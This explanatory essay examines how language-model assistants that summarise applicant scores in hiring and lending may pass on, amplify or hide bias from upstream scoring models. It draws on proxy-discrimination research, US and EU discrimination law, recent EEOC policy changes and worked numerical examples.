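# Do generative AI assistants launder bias from upstream scores into human decisions?

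## From score to summary to decision

Employers and lenders often use software to score applicants. A statistical model rates how well a candidate fits a vacancy, or how likely a borrower is to repay, and a recruiter or credit analyst looks at the score before deciding. Some companies now place a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, between the score and the person who acts on it. The language model turns the score and the application file into a summary, a draft memo or a set of reasons. If the score disadvantages one group, the neutral-sounding text may carry that disadvantage into the decision. Critics of automated decisions use the term "bias laundering" for discrimination that looks neutral after passing through a machine.

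An upstream model uses data about a person to score, rank or classify them before any text is written. Its output, called a score here, can be a number, a grade, a rank or a recommendation. An assistant, meaning a language model that summarises, explains or drafts for a human decision-maker, then writes a paragraph from the score and the person's file. The decision-maker reads the paragraph and decides.

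SAP's *Introducing Winston Match*, a training page for the software company's recruiting product, gives an example of a hiring score. The matching model compares a candidate's skills, work history and education with the job's requirements. It rates each factor and combines the ratings, using algorithms trained on large datasets of real hiring outcomes. The candidate in the example gets an overall score of 3, or "High", with "Very High" for skills and work experience and "Low" for education. An assistant given this result and the résumé might write that the candidate has strong, relevant experience but little formal education. The recruiter would then read that sentence before choosing whom to interview.

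*An approach to integrate generative artificial intelligence into automated credit decision-making processes* (Quirini, Guerra and Mariani, 2025) describes the whole chain for household loans. Quirini works at the Italian bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena, and Guerra and Mariani work at the credit bureau Experian. Their upstream model combines estimated default risk, an affordability index based on ratios such as debt to income, a set of rules about the applicant's past behaviour, and the loan's projected profit. It returns green for approval, red for rejection or yellow for manual review. The result and its supporting figures go directly to a language model, which retrieves the relevant law and bank policy from a library of approved documents. The language model checks the result against them and writes a rationale for the credit analyst. In the paper's sample rationale, the applicant's instalments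 would take 33% of income and the loan's projected value to the bank is minus €640, so the request fails the thresholds in Policy Section 2.3.

### Which companies state that the assistant sees the score

Lenders and their suppliers are the most explicit about feeding scores to language models. Quirini and colleagues state that the scoring system sends its output to the language model. They refer to a "current implementation" but don't say whether the bank uses it on live applications. *Harnessing generative AI to enhance credit risk assessment*, an undated page from the credit-reporting firm CreditorWatch, describes a language model that turns the output of the firm's scoring model into plain explanations for sales staff and clients. The firm was still testing the system internally. *AI That's Credit Smart, Maximizes Edge whilst Minimizing Risks (Part II)* (Cheong, Singh and Nagarajan, 2026)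 reports that S&P Global's Credit Memo Builder drafts memos from sources that include credit scores for unrated companies. These memos support loan underwriting and other credit decisions.

CreditorWatch and S&P Global score businesses, which have no race or sex, so their products are evidence that the arrangement exists but offer little evidence about disparities between people. Few firms seem to use such tools so far. When S&P surveyed credit-risk professionals at 39 firms, only 5%, or about two, were using AI-enabled tools.

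Hiring vendors describe their scores and explanations in some detail but are vaguer about whether one is used to produce the other. Eightfold (2025) shows recruiters a match score from 0 to 5 with a breakdown by skills, work experience and job titles, but does not state that a language model writes the breakdown. According to Franklin Templeton's *AI policy* (2026), the asset manager's recruiters may see a Fit Score based on job title, skills, work experience and sometimes location. People make every hiring decision, and the policy mentions no generated summary of the candidate. In Bullhorn's *Screening Summary*, the overall score appears at the top of the summary, so a recruiter sees both together even if the text was generated without using the score.

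Other vendors have combined the scoring and summary steps. In an option that Workday (2026) released in August for its HiredScore product, a language model compares the résumé with each qualification that the job requires. Those comparisons determine the candidate's grade, from A to D, and recruiters see an explanation for each one. Employ's *Talent Fit AI Brief* describes a language model that reads an anonymised résumé, judges whether the candidate is a fit, and lists strengths, key considerations and points to clarify. Neither company describes a separate assistant that reads a finished score. If the language model misreads the résumé, the mistake can affect both the rating and the explanation. PageUp's *AI-Generated Candidate Summary* describes a summary without a score, produced by a model that the company neither trained nor designed to rank applicants.

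*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers the best evidence that employers score résumés and then summarise them. The researchers interviewed several corporations that use language models in hiring and built a test pipeline based on the interviews. One model ranks résumés against a job posting, and another summarises those that make the shortlist. The summariser receives only the résumé, but the ranking still affects what the recruiter reads because it determines which candidates get a summary.

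### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American discrimination law has two ideas that apply at different points in the chain. One is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability that the law restricts as a basis for decisions. In a 2004 field experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan changed only the names on résumés, using names such as Emily and Lakisha, and found significant differences in interview callbacks (cited in the Eightfold paper *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*).

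Disparate impact arises when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. For example, an employer that marks down all applicants with employment gaps would cause disparate impact if the rule removed many more women than men and such gaps did not predict job performance.

An upstream model that never receives anyone's race or sex can still produce a disparate impact if the features it is allowed to use are partial proxies for those traits. If an assistant describes the same résumé less warmly under a different name, that looks more like disparate treatment. Both problems could affect the same paragraph about a candidate.

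### Where the phrase comes from

In *Machine learning is like money laundering for bias*, the text of a ten-minute talk to social scientists in Berkeley, Ceglowski (2016) argued that machine learning gives programmers the control without responsibility that they wanted. People can accuse the author of an ordinary algorithm of rigging it, but Ceglowski argued that machine learning makes existing arrangements look mathematically necessary, and nobody has to answer for them. Ceglowski repeated the money-laundering comparison that year in a talk at the Library of Congress, which Durusau (2016) shared on a blog in *Deep-Fried Data*. Willison (2019) posted a later version about lending, in which Ceglowski called machine learning a way to blame algorithms for a wish to escape the industry's rules on discrimination.

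In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham quote the 2016 talk and observe that Ceglowski does not explain what laundering is or why it matters morally. They define a wider concept, agency laundering, in which a person brings in a process that seems neutral or reliable, lets it hide how far the outcome was the person's own doing, and so fails to account for the result. They give the example of a department chair who wants to abolish a subject and hands the decision to a committee, knowing in advance how its members will vote.

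Rubel and colleagues also distinguish laundering from masking, the deliberate use of an algorithm to conceal an intent to discriminate. The distinction matters in hiring and lending because a recruiter, for example, may follow a skewed summary in good faith. It also shifts attention from motives to effects, which researchers can measure.

### Passing on, amplifying, narrowing, obscuring

Laundering can be defined testably as the process by which a discriminatory signal reaches a decision in a form that looks neutral and no longer shows its source. Ceglowski had in mind the score, which turns biased records into a number that looks clean. An assistant adds a step by turning that number into reasons. The text it produces can change how large a disparity is, how visible it is, or both.

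Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and that a recruiter who saw only the scores would interview 50 men and 30 women. If the same recruiter also reads the assistant's text and still interviews 50 men and 30 women, the text has passed the disparity on. If the recruiter instead interviews 50 men and 20 women, perhaps because the assistant describes high-scoring women less enthusiastically, the text has amplified it. The text might also narrow the gap, for instance to 50 men and 40 women, by drawing attention to relevant experience that the score undervalued. Establishing any of these effects requires comparing decisions made with and without the text, and a large gap in the final decisions is not enough.

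Obscuring a disparity means making its size or source harder to detect. A text can do this whether the figures are 50 and 20, 50 and 30, or 50 and 40. A text can also make a disparity easier to detect. For example, an assistant that reports a low score and adds that a two-year employment gap accounts for most of it gives the recruiter something to question. The test for obscuring is therefore whether people who read the text notice a skewed score less often than people who see the score alone.

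Laundering does not require amplification. A disparity that stays the same size still meets the definition if acceptable reasons hide it. When a recruiter simply follows a bare score, the disparity may be just as large, but anyone who looks can trace it to the scoring model.

### How a text can hide a disparity it does not enlarge

An auditor can sort scores by group, compare the averages and see a gap within minutes. Employ monitors its own tool's verdicts in roughly this way, comparing each group's pass rate and setting an alert for when the ratio between these rates drops too low. The strengths and considerations that come with each verdict can't be compared this way until someone decides what counts as a favourable sentence.

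Prose can also present a model's estimate as a fact about the applicant. The minus €640 in the Italian example is a projection based on the modelled probability that the applicant will pay each instalment, but it reads like a figure from a bank statement. If the model underestimates repayment for some group, the analyst receives a wrong amount in euros with a policy section attached. The analyst can confirm that the amount falls below the threshold without detecting the error.

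The origin of the information tends to get lost between score, summary and decision. UnHerd (2017) called a similar case in policing "data laundering". Readers would be wary of evidence from a police force with a known history of racism. Once someone has combined the same records with other data, run them through a complex algorithm and presented the result elsewhere, that context is gone, but the effect may be the same.

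For *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four language models write nearly a million résumé summaries, changing only the applicant's name between versions and telling the models to refer to every applicant in neutral terms. The sentences that restated facts stayed largely stable, but the sentence that judged the applicant's fit varied slightly with the name. Because 99.6% of the summaries left out the first name and none contained a surname or a gendered pronoun, a recruiter reading one could not have told that the name had made any difference. PageUp keeps gender, race and ethnicity out of its summaries to guard against bias, and this may well help, since recruiters cannot react to details they do not see. But the omission also removes a clue they would need to spot a slanted summary, although PageUp does let them open the source material.

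A disparity is also a pattern across many files, and a recruiter or analyst usually reads one file at a time. Quirini and colleagues suggest that their language model can identify when a rule or score may produce a disparate impact, because it has access to the relevant law and policy. They do not test this claim, and they stress that the model checks each decision individually, not across the portfolio. That limit weakens the claim, because a single refusal can look reasonable while refusals as a whole fall far more heavily on one group. The model cannot detect that pattern from legal text without the figures for the other applicants.

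### Three sources of bias in one decision

If 50 men and 20 women get interviews, the final count is not enough to tell where the gap arose. The scores may already have been that skewed. The assistant may have treated men's and women's files differently, whatever their scores. Or the recruiter may have favoured men even though the summaries were even-handed. Each cause needs a different remedy, so rewriting the assistant's instructions will achieve little if the gap comes from the scoring model.

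Seshadri and colleagues tested ranking and summarising separately for this reason, and found that most of the bias in their pipeline came from ranking. Rankings also shifted after trivial edits, such as a few typos or altered line breaks, sometimes about as much as when the applicant's name changed. Part of what looks like bias in a score may therefore be sensitivity to small changes of any kind, which hurts applicants more or less at random. Neither their summariser nor the models that Nghiem and colleagues tested received a score, so both studies isolate the assistant's own reading of the file and cannot show how an assistant responds to a biased score.

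The human contribution is hard to isolate because people, too, give reasons after the fact. Rubel and colleagues discuss the sentencing of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin, where COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, had rated Loomis a high risk of reoffending. The judge referred to the rating, imposed a sentence in the maximum range, and explained that Loomis's conduct and history led to a similar conclusion. That explanation may be accurate, but Rubel and colleagues allow that the judge may have been confabulating, attaching personal reasons to an outcome the tool had already determined. If so, the judge's explanation hid how much the score had influenced the sentence, even though no language model was involved.

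## How protected traits enter a score through proxies

An employer or lender that wants to keep sex or race out of a score can delete that column from the data. Cofone argues in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* that this rarely protects anyone, because other information acts as a proxy. Suppose the outcome a model learns to predict, such as a performance rating, differs between men and women, and so does some permitted feature. Using that feature improves the model's predictions, so training leads the model to use it, and part of the difference between men and women ends up in the score.

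### A penalty learned from old ratings

In an invented example, an employer trains a model on the ratings of 200 past employees, 100 men and 100 women. All were equally able and deserved a rating of 80, but their managers gave the men 80 and, out of prejudice, gave the women 70. Before joining, the women had spent an average of 1.5 years out of work and the men 0.5 years. The model receives each person's years out of work but not their sex.

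| Years out of work | Men | Women | Average past rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 80 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| 2 | 0 | 50 | 70 |

The average rating falls by exactly 5 points for each year out of work, so the best-fitting rule is score = 80 − 5 × years out. Time out of work predicts low ratings only because the people with more of it were more often women, not because it made anyone worse at the job. The rule still improves the model by the standard used in training, because it cuts the average squared error to 12.5, from 25 for a model that gives everyone 75.

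If the employer applies the rule to new applicants with the same work histories, men will average 77.5 and women 72.5, although nobody entered the applicants' sex. The gap equals the weight times the difference in average years out, or 5 × 1 = 5 points, which is half of the managers' 10-point prejudice. The penalty now depends on years out rather than sex, so a man with one year out loses 5 points that the managers didn't take from men like him. A feature that predicted sex more accurately would have carried over more of the 10 points.

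In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), an influential law review article, Barocas and Selbst described several ways bias can enter a score, including through prejudiced ratings. They had summarised the article's argument for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015). They explained that if an employer has consistently rejected applicants with degrees from women's colleges or historically black colleges, a model trained on those decisions can learn to do the same. Bias can also come from the definition of a "good" employee, from records that contain too few members of a group, or from details that are too coarse. For instance, a university's reputation is a weak indicator of an applicant's skills, and members of some protected groups graduate less often from prestigious universities.

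Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested how some of these problems combine. In seven datasets, they changed a chosen share of a disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable. They trained models on the altered records and tested them on unaltered ones. Their main measure was the gap between groups in how often the models correctly predicted a favourable outcome for people who had one.

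In census data on income, the gap between men and women rose from 0.08 to 0.21 when the researchers altered a fifth of the women's favourable records, and to 0.55 when they altered all of them. A person's sex was very easy to predict from the other features, with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In data on reoffending, where race was much harder to predict from the other features (0.69), even altering every favourable record did not significantly change the gap. The altered records did less damage when the researchers removed the features most closely correlated with the protected trait, one at a time.

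Having too few records of the disadvantaged group mattered much less. In most of the datasets, the gap barely changed even when the researchers removed that group from the training data. This weakens one of Barocas and Selbst's concerns but strengthens another, because strong proxies did the most harm when combined with unfair past judgements. However, the researchers created the unfairness themselves, so their results cannot show how unfair real hiring or lending records are.

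### What counts as proxy discrimination

Scholars agree on this mechanism but not on which cases count as "proxy discrimination". In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, the law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) limit the term to neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group and are useful to the firm at least partly because of that disproportionate harm. They complain that earlier writers, including Barocas and Selbst, conflated this with cases in which a useful feature merely happens to correlate with a protected trait.

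Prince and Schwarcz's main illustration is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of those cancers, so the insurer is discriminating by proxy on genetic information. The higher price also falls mainly on African Americans, but race is not what makes membership predictive, so Prince and Schwarcz would call the racial effect an ordinary disparate impact.

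The definition suggests adding the protected trait to the model to check whether the feature still predicts anything. In the employment example, adding sex reduces the weight on years out of work to zero, because sex accounts for the whole difference in ratings. If a year out instead lowered everyone's performance by 5 points, the weight would stay at 5 after sex was added. The women would still score 5 points lower on average, but Prince and Schwarcz would no longer call this proxy discrimination.

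They also distinguish cases by why the trait predicts the outcome:

- The trait may cause the outcome, as the gene for Huntington's disease causes the illness. A model denied the genetic test will use whatever hints at its result, such as visits to a support group's website.
- The trait may stand in for something that is hard to measure. Sex predicts car insurance claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and insurers have had little direct data on care.
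- The trait may stand in for something measurable that the model lacks. If a job requires height and the data omits it, a model might use viewing habits to infer sex, and sex to infer height.

Better data can solve the last problem completely, because applicants' sex adds no useful information once a model has their heights. It may eventually solve the car insurance problem too, as insurers record sudden braking and other driving behaviour. But it cannot solve the first. Prince and Schwarcz conclude that proxy discrimination is virtually inevitable when the law bans the use of a predictive trait and no permitted data captures the same information more directly. More data and better models then make the discrimination worse by supplying less obvious proxies.

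That conclusion assumes accurate training records. In the employment example, the women's ratings were wrong, and correcting them would remove the penalty. Real cases are also likely to involve several causes. Prince and Schwarcz give the example of sex, which affects life expectancy partly through hormones, partly through smoking and drinking, and partly through social roles that are hard to measure. They concede that identifying proxy discrimination is immensely difficult in practice.

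Computer scientists have tended to use broader definitions. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) does not require that anyone chose the proxy because the quality they wanted was hard to observe. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) separates proxy capacity, which is how well a feature reveals the trait, from proxy use, which is how far the model relies on the feature. Other definitions often blur the two. A photograph may reveal skin colour without the model using it to anyone's disadvantage. In a simple linear model, a feature's weight measures its use, so the 5 points per year would show how far the model relies on years out of work. That feature has only partial capacity, since in the example it reveals the trait for everyone with no years or two years out of work but for nobody with one.

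Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define discrimination in terms of cause and effect. Their approach starts with a diagram of what influences what, with arrows running, for example, from sex to years out of work and from there to the score. On what they call the sceptical view, every path from the trait to the score is suspect unless it passes through a "resolving variable", a feature whose link to the trait people accept as fair. Their example is the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than men overall. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and within departments they did slightly better than men. This clears the university only if choice of department counts as a fair explanation.

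The benevolent view starts from the other end and allows every path except those through features that someone has labelled as proxies. The test is to imagine setting the proxy to different values while leaving its own causes alone. A score R is free of proxy discrimination based on a feature P if, for any two values p and p′,

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)).

Here "do" means changing the feature's value by intervention, rather than finding people who already have that value. In the employment example, changing an applicant's years out from zero to two lowers the score from 80 to 70, so the score violates the rule. It would do so even if a year out did harm performance, as long as the feature kept its label. Choosing the label therefore requires a moral judgement that the formula cannot supply.

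Kilbertus and colleagues also proved that no criterion based only on observed data can generally determine whether a score contains discrimination that a resolving variable does not explain, because two different causal histories can produce identical records. An auditor with perfect data on every applicant would still need an argument about why women had more years out and whether those years should count.

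### When a proxy counts as direct discrimination

European law has a similar dispute, in which direct discrimination roughly corresponds to disparate treatment and indirect discrimination to disparate impact. An employer can defend indirect discrimination by showing that the practice is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim, but direct discrimination generally has no such defence. Whether an employer can use this defence for a proxy therefore depends largely on how the discrimination is classified. According to *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025), accidental discrimination by proxy is usually indirect. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) challenged the consensus behind that view and argued that some bias in widely used systems might be direct.

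In the clearest cases of direct discrimination by proxy, according to Weerts and colleagues, the feature has an "inextricable link" to the protected trait and significantly influences the worse treatment. In *Dekker*, the EU's Court of Justice held that rejecting someone for being pregnant is direct sex discrimination. In the British case *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 had to pay while women of the same age did not, so the rule discriminated directly even though it never mentioned sex.

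British courts generally require this kind of "exact correspondence", meaning that everyone the rule disadvantages has the protected trait. The Court of Justice has been less strict. In *WABE*, it held that an employer's ban on large, conspicuous religious or political signs could be direct discrimination because some religions require such signs, even though people may also wear them for political reasons. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) treats the status of close proxies as an open question in Britain, but regards indirect discrimination as the more plausible claim when the proxy is less closely linked to the trait.

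A penalty for years out of work would probably be indirect discrimination on either approach, because it also lowers some men's scores. Everyone with two years out in the example is a woman, but a perfect match in a small sample proves little. Weerts and colleagues found such a match in census data, where all 23 people born in Laos belonged to the same racial category, and doubted that a court would accept birthplace as inextricably linked to race. A model that specifically penalised time out for pregnancy would be much closer to *Dekker*. Several harmless features can also combine into a very close proxy. For example, if a school once admitted only boys but now takes girls, a person's age and attendance there may together reveal their sex exactly, though attendance alone reveals little.

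American law leaves less room for this argument, because disparate treatment generally requires intent or an explicit classification. Prince and Schwarcz cite *Hazen Paper v. Biggins*, in which the Supreme Court held that firing a worker whose pension was about to vest was not in itself age discrimination. The outcome would have been different if the employer had targeted pension status because it assumed such workers were older. Accidental proxies therefore usually fall under disparate impact, and federal support for that theory has weakened. Banks and colleagues note in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (2026) that President Trump issued an executive order condemning disparate impact and directing agencies to stop using it as a basis for liability.

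### Reasons to keep a correlated feature

A feature that correlates with a protected trait may also measure something an employer or lender has good reason to care about. Barocas and Selbst told the commission about Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon leave. Evolv found that commuting distance was one of the best predictors, but dropped it because residential segregation ties distance to race. Other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst called such models "too good" because they accurately reflect an unequal world. They saw no obvious way to decide how strong a correlation must be to cause concern, or how relevant a feature must be to justify keeping it.

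Insurers face the same problem with credit histories, which predict claims but tend to be worse for low-income and minority customers. Critics suspect that the histories stand in for income or race. Prince and Schwarcz think much of the evidence suggests that credit histories instead reflect how careful a customer is, which would make them a relevant measure with an unequal effect.

Removing information can also hurt the people its removal was meant to protect. Prince and Schwarcz cite Agan and Starr's field experiment on "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking about criminal records. Agan and Starr argued that the policies encourage racial discrimination, presumably because employers who cannot see applicants' records use race to guess who has one. A model without applicants' heights can similarly use sex as a proxy for height. Adding detail sometimes helps for the same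 reason. According to Barocas and Selbst, recruiting tools that use information beyond credentials have identified skilled people whom employers had overlooked, and have made some workforces more diverse.

In *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, Fagan proposes a compromise in which a proxy is removed whenever this does not reduce accuracy. In Fagan's example, a bank predicts default from surname changes and the number of joint accounts, both of which merely reveal divorce. If an applicant's military service predicts default equally well and is unrelated to marriage, the bank should use that instead. Fagan largely leaves harder trade-offs to lawmakers, who could cap how much a model may rely on proxies.

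The result of Fagan's rule depends on how accuracy is measured. In the employment example, deleting years out doubles the model's error in predicting the managers' ratings, so the rule would not require its removal. But deleting it reduces the average squared error from 37.5 to 25 when the predictions are compared with what the employees deserved. If prejudice has distorted the recorded outcomes, a test against those outcomes will overstate how much accuracy is lost by removing a proxy.

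Deletion may also fail because the proxy has affected other features. Suppose that each year out lowers a person's most recent salary by £2,000, and that the model also awards one point per £1,000 of salary. An employer that deletes years out will still take 2 points per year through the salary. Kilbertus and colleagues give the general condition. If λ₁ is the weight on the proxy, λ₂ the weight on the other feature, and β the effect of the proxy on that feature, the proxy has no overall influence only when

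λ₁ + λ₂β = 0.

With λ₂ = 1 and β = −2, the weight λ₁ must be +2. The model needs the years out as an input so that it can add 2 points for each of them, which is impossible if the employer has deleted the column. Even this correction does not remove any effect that sex has on salary by other routes.

Cofone describes a similar paradox in the law, where a decision-maker must ignore the protected trait to avoid disparate treatment but consider it to avoid disparate impact. In the employment example, discovering that the weight on years out came from prejudice would require recording which employees were women.

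### From a penalty to a phrase

Suppose an assistant summarises an applicant who has been out of work for two years. The upstream model's record shows a weight of −5 per year, a deduction of 10 points and a score of 70. Without inventing anything, the assistant might write that the candidate has solid experience but that gaps in employment are a concern. *Algorithmic discrimination* lists "gaps in employment history" among the features that can correlate with race or gender, but recruiters know the phrase as a common criticism of a candidate's record. The summary therefore presents a statistical association with past ratings as a judgement about merit.

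The phrase also leaves out the size of the penalty. If the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 75, the 10 points are the only reason this applicant doesn't get an interview, yet the same phrase could describe a half-point deduction. A recruiter who already dislikes gaps might count them a second time without knowing that the score already includes them. The phrase doesn't explain the weight either. The recruiter will probably assume that people with gaps performed worse, when managers had actually underrated women.

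A vaguely worded explanation can even pass a formal test for bias. Under one definition in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI* (2025), an explanation that never mentions the protected trait is still a factor in proxy discrimination if all the real people it applies to share that trait. In the example, "two years out of work" meets the definition because it applies to 50 women and no men. "Gaps in employment" applies to 100 women and 50 men, so it doesn't meet the definition, even though the applicant's score and the reason for it are the same. The definition is also fragile, because one man with two years out of work would change the first result.

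Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, make the strongest case against worrying that algorithms hide discrimination. They argue that when people produce unequal outcomes, the causes are opaque and hard to separate from "holistic judgment", whereas an algorithm's practices are specified and its outputs reproducible. This is true of the 5-point weight, because anyone with access to the model can change two years out to zero and see the score rise from 70 to 80. It is much less true of a sentence about gaps in employment, which resembles the holistic judgment they consider hard to examine.

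The employer keeps this advantage if it makes the model and its weights available alongside the text. But even a summary that reported the full 10-point deduction would not reveal the prejudice in the original ratings. To find it, someone would have to compare the ratings of equally able men and women.

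## Measuring a disparity as it moves from step to step

Auditors usually compare groups by selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who get through a given step. If 70 of 100 men and 63 of 100 women get through, the rates are 70% and 63%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate among the groups, so the women's impact ratio is 63/70, or 0.90.

American employers often judge this ratio by the four-fifths rule, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted the guidelines in 1978. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8, but not a higher one, as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact.

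The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates unusual.

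These exceptions matter because a ratio doesn't reflect sample size. If an employer interviews three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, but interviewing one more woman would make the rates equal. With 10,000 applicants in each group and rates of 70% and 63%, the ratio of 0.90 looks acceptable, but the gap is about ten times its standard error, so chance cannot plausibly explain it.

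The ratio also depends heavily on whether an auditor counts successes or failures. Suppose 99% of one group and 96% of another pass a background check. The impact ratio is 0.97, but the second group fails four times as often.

### What the rule leaves out of the legal test

The four-fifths rule does not appear in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the three steps of a disparate impact case. The person suing must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer shows this, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an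 equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

The four-fifths rule helps with part of the first step. A ratio of 0.70 is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which practice caused the disparity or whether the employer had a good reason for that practice. A ratio of 0.85 doesn't prevent a lawsuit.

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) argue in *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact* that computer scientists have lost this distinction. Researchers turned one part of disparate impact law into a formula and called it "disparate impact", and popular fairness software then included it. Watkins and colleagues object that this removes the legal context and gives the number a moral force that the original rule never had. A developer who sees 0.81 on a dashboard may conclude that the model is lawful, or even fair, when the agencies meant the threshold only to help them decide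 which cases deserved a closer look.

The Eightfold paper *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* describes one language model's ratio of 0.809 as slightly above the "required four-fifths threshold". Title VII does not require a four-fifths ratio, and the paper's reported margin of error of 0.040 extends down to 0.769.

### Federal agencies' retreat from disparate impact

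The agencies that wrote the guidelines are now abandoning them. As recently as 2023, the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* explained how the existing adverse impact rules might apply to AI selection tools. In February 2026, EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel replied on June 9 that they were not. The department presented the opinion as carrying out President Trump's executive order against disparate impact liability.

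The office's main argument is that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions based on race. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the New Haven fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The office argues that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so an employer that fears lawsuits will adjust its numbers by race. The office would therefore keep disparate impact only as a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

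On this reading, an employer only has to show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Tests and other selection procedures would be presumed to be job-related. The office also objects to the guidelines' demands for validation, meaning evidence that a test measures or predicts job performance. It counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for one type of validation study alone.

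*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 case that established disparate impact liability, is the hardest precedent for this argument. The Supreme Court ruled against the employer's diploma and test requirements even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The office replies that the company's history of segregated jobs made intentional discrimination a serious risk. That may explain the facts of *Griggs*, but the Court also held that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices and "not simply the motivation".

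The opinion neither amends Title VII nor binds courts, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that workers can still bring private claims and claims under state law. The opinion does not address age discrimination or mention the four-fifths rule by name. It also accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination, so an impact ratio could still matter in court under the office's theory.

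Its effect on the agencies has been much greater. OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, responded with an interim rule that removes the guidelines from its hiring regulations but keeps the requirement that hiring practices be job-related. The law firm Seyfarth's briefing *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the EEOC's plans to rescind the guidelines' interpretive rules and recordkeeping requirements. The EEOC also intends to rely on disparate impact as little as possible in enforcement.

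The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action on the interpretive rules in November 2026, with the rules taking effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has since gone to the White House for review. Seyfarth notes that existing requirements apply until the new rules take effect.

The recordkeeping plans may matter more than the fate of the 0.8 threshold, because nobody can calculate an impact ratio without knowing applicants' groups. DirectEmployers (2026) reported that on June 24, federal officials extended approval for the guidelines' recordkeeping until June 2029. About a week later, the EEOC announced its plan to end that recordkeeping. In July, the commission voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual workforce reports that large employers have filed since 1966, according to Greene (2026)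 in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*.

Seyfarth points out that these two requirements together have given employers the legal basis for collecting race and sex data from applicants and employees. The EEOC considers the workforce reports unnecessary for enforcing the law and too burdensome. But an employer that stopped asking applicants about race and sex would find it much harder to notice a skewed score, let alone a skewed summary.

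### How neutral labels can widen a gap

Suppose an upstream model scores 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 30 applicants score 80 or more and 40 score from 60 to 79. In group B, the figures are 18 and 45. The employer rejects everyone below 60, which leaves 70 applicants from group A and 63 from group B, a B-to-A ratio of 0.90.

An assistant then writes a summary of each remaining applicant. It describes those who scored 80 or more as "strong" and those who scored 60 to 79 as "adequate". The recruiter has limited time and interviews only the "strong" candidates.

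| Step | Group A | Group B | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants scoring 60 or more | 70 of 100 (70%) | 63 of 100 (63%) | 0.90 |
| Interviewed, among those scoring 60 or more | 30 of 70 (42.9%) | 18 of 63 (28.6%) | 0.67 |
| Interviewed, among all applicants | 30 of 100 (30%) | 18 of 100 (18%) | 0.60 |

The ratio has fallen from 0.90 to 0.60, although the assistant applied the same rule to everyone and added no information about group. The scores already contained a large gap near the top. A cutoff of 60 hid most of that gap because group B had more applicants in the middle range, but the gap reappeared when the assistant used the word "strong".

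The labels amplified the disparity if a recruiter who saw only the scores would have interviewed everyone with 60 or more. If that recruiter would have interviewed only applicants with 80 or more, the labels passed the disparity on without increasing it.

The ratios multiply because each group's overall selection rate is the product of its rates at the separate steps:

(0.63 × 0.286) / (0.70 × 0.429) = 0.90 × 0.667 = 0.60.

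This works for any number of steps, as long as each step counts only the people who passed the previous one and every ratio has the same group in the denominator. If group B does better at some step, the ratio for that step is above 1 and raises the overall ratio.

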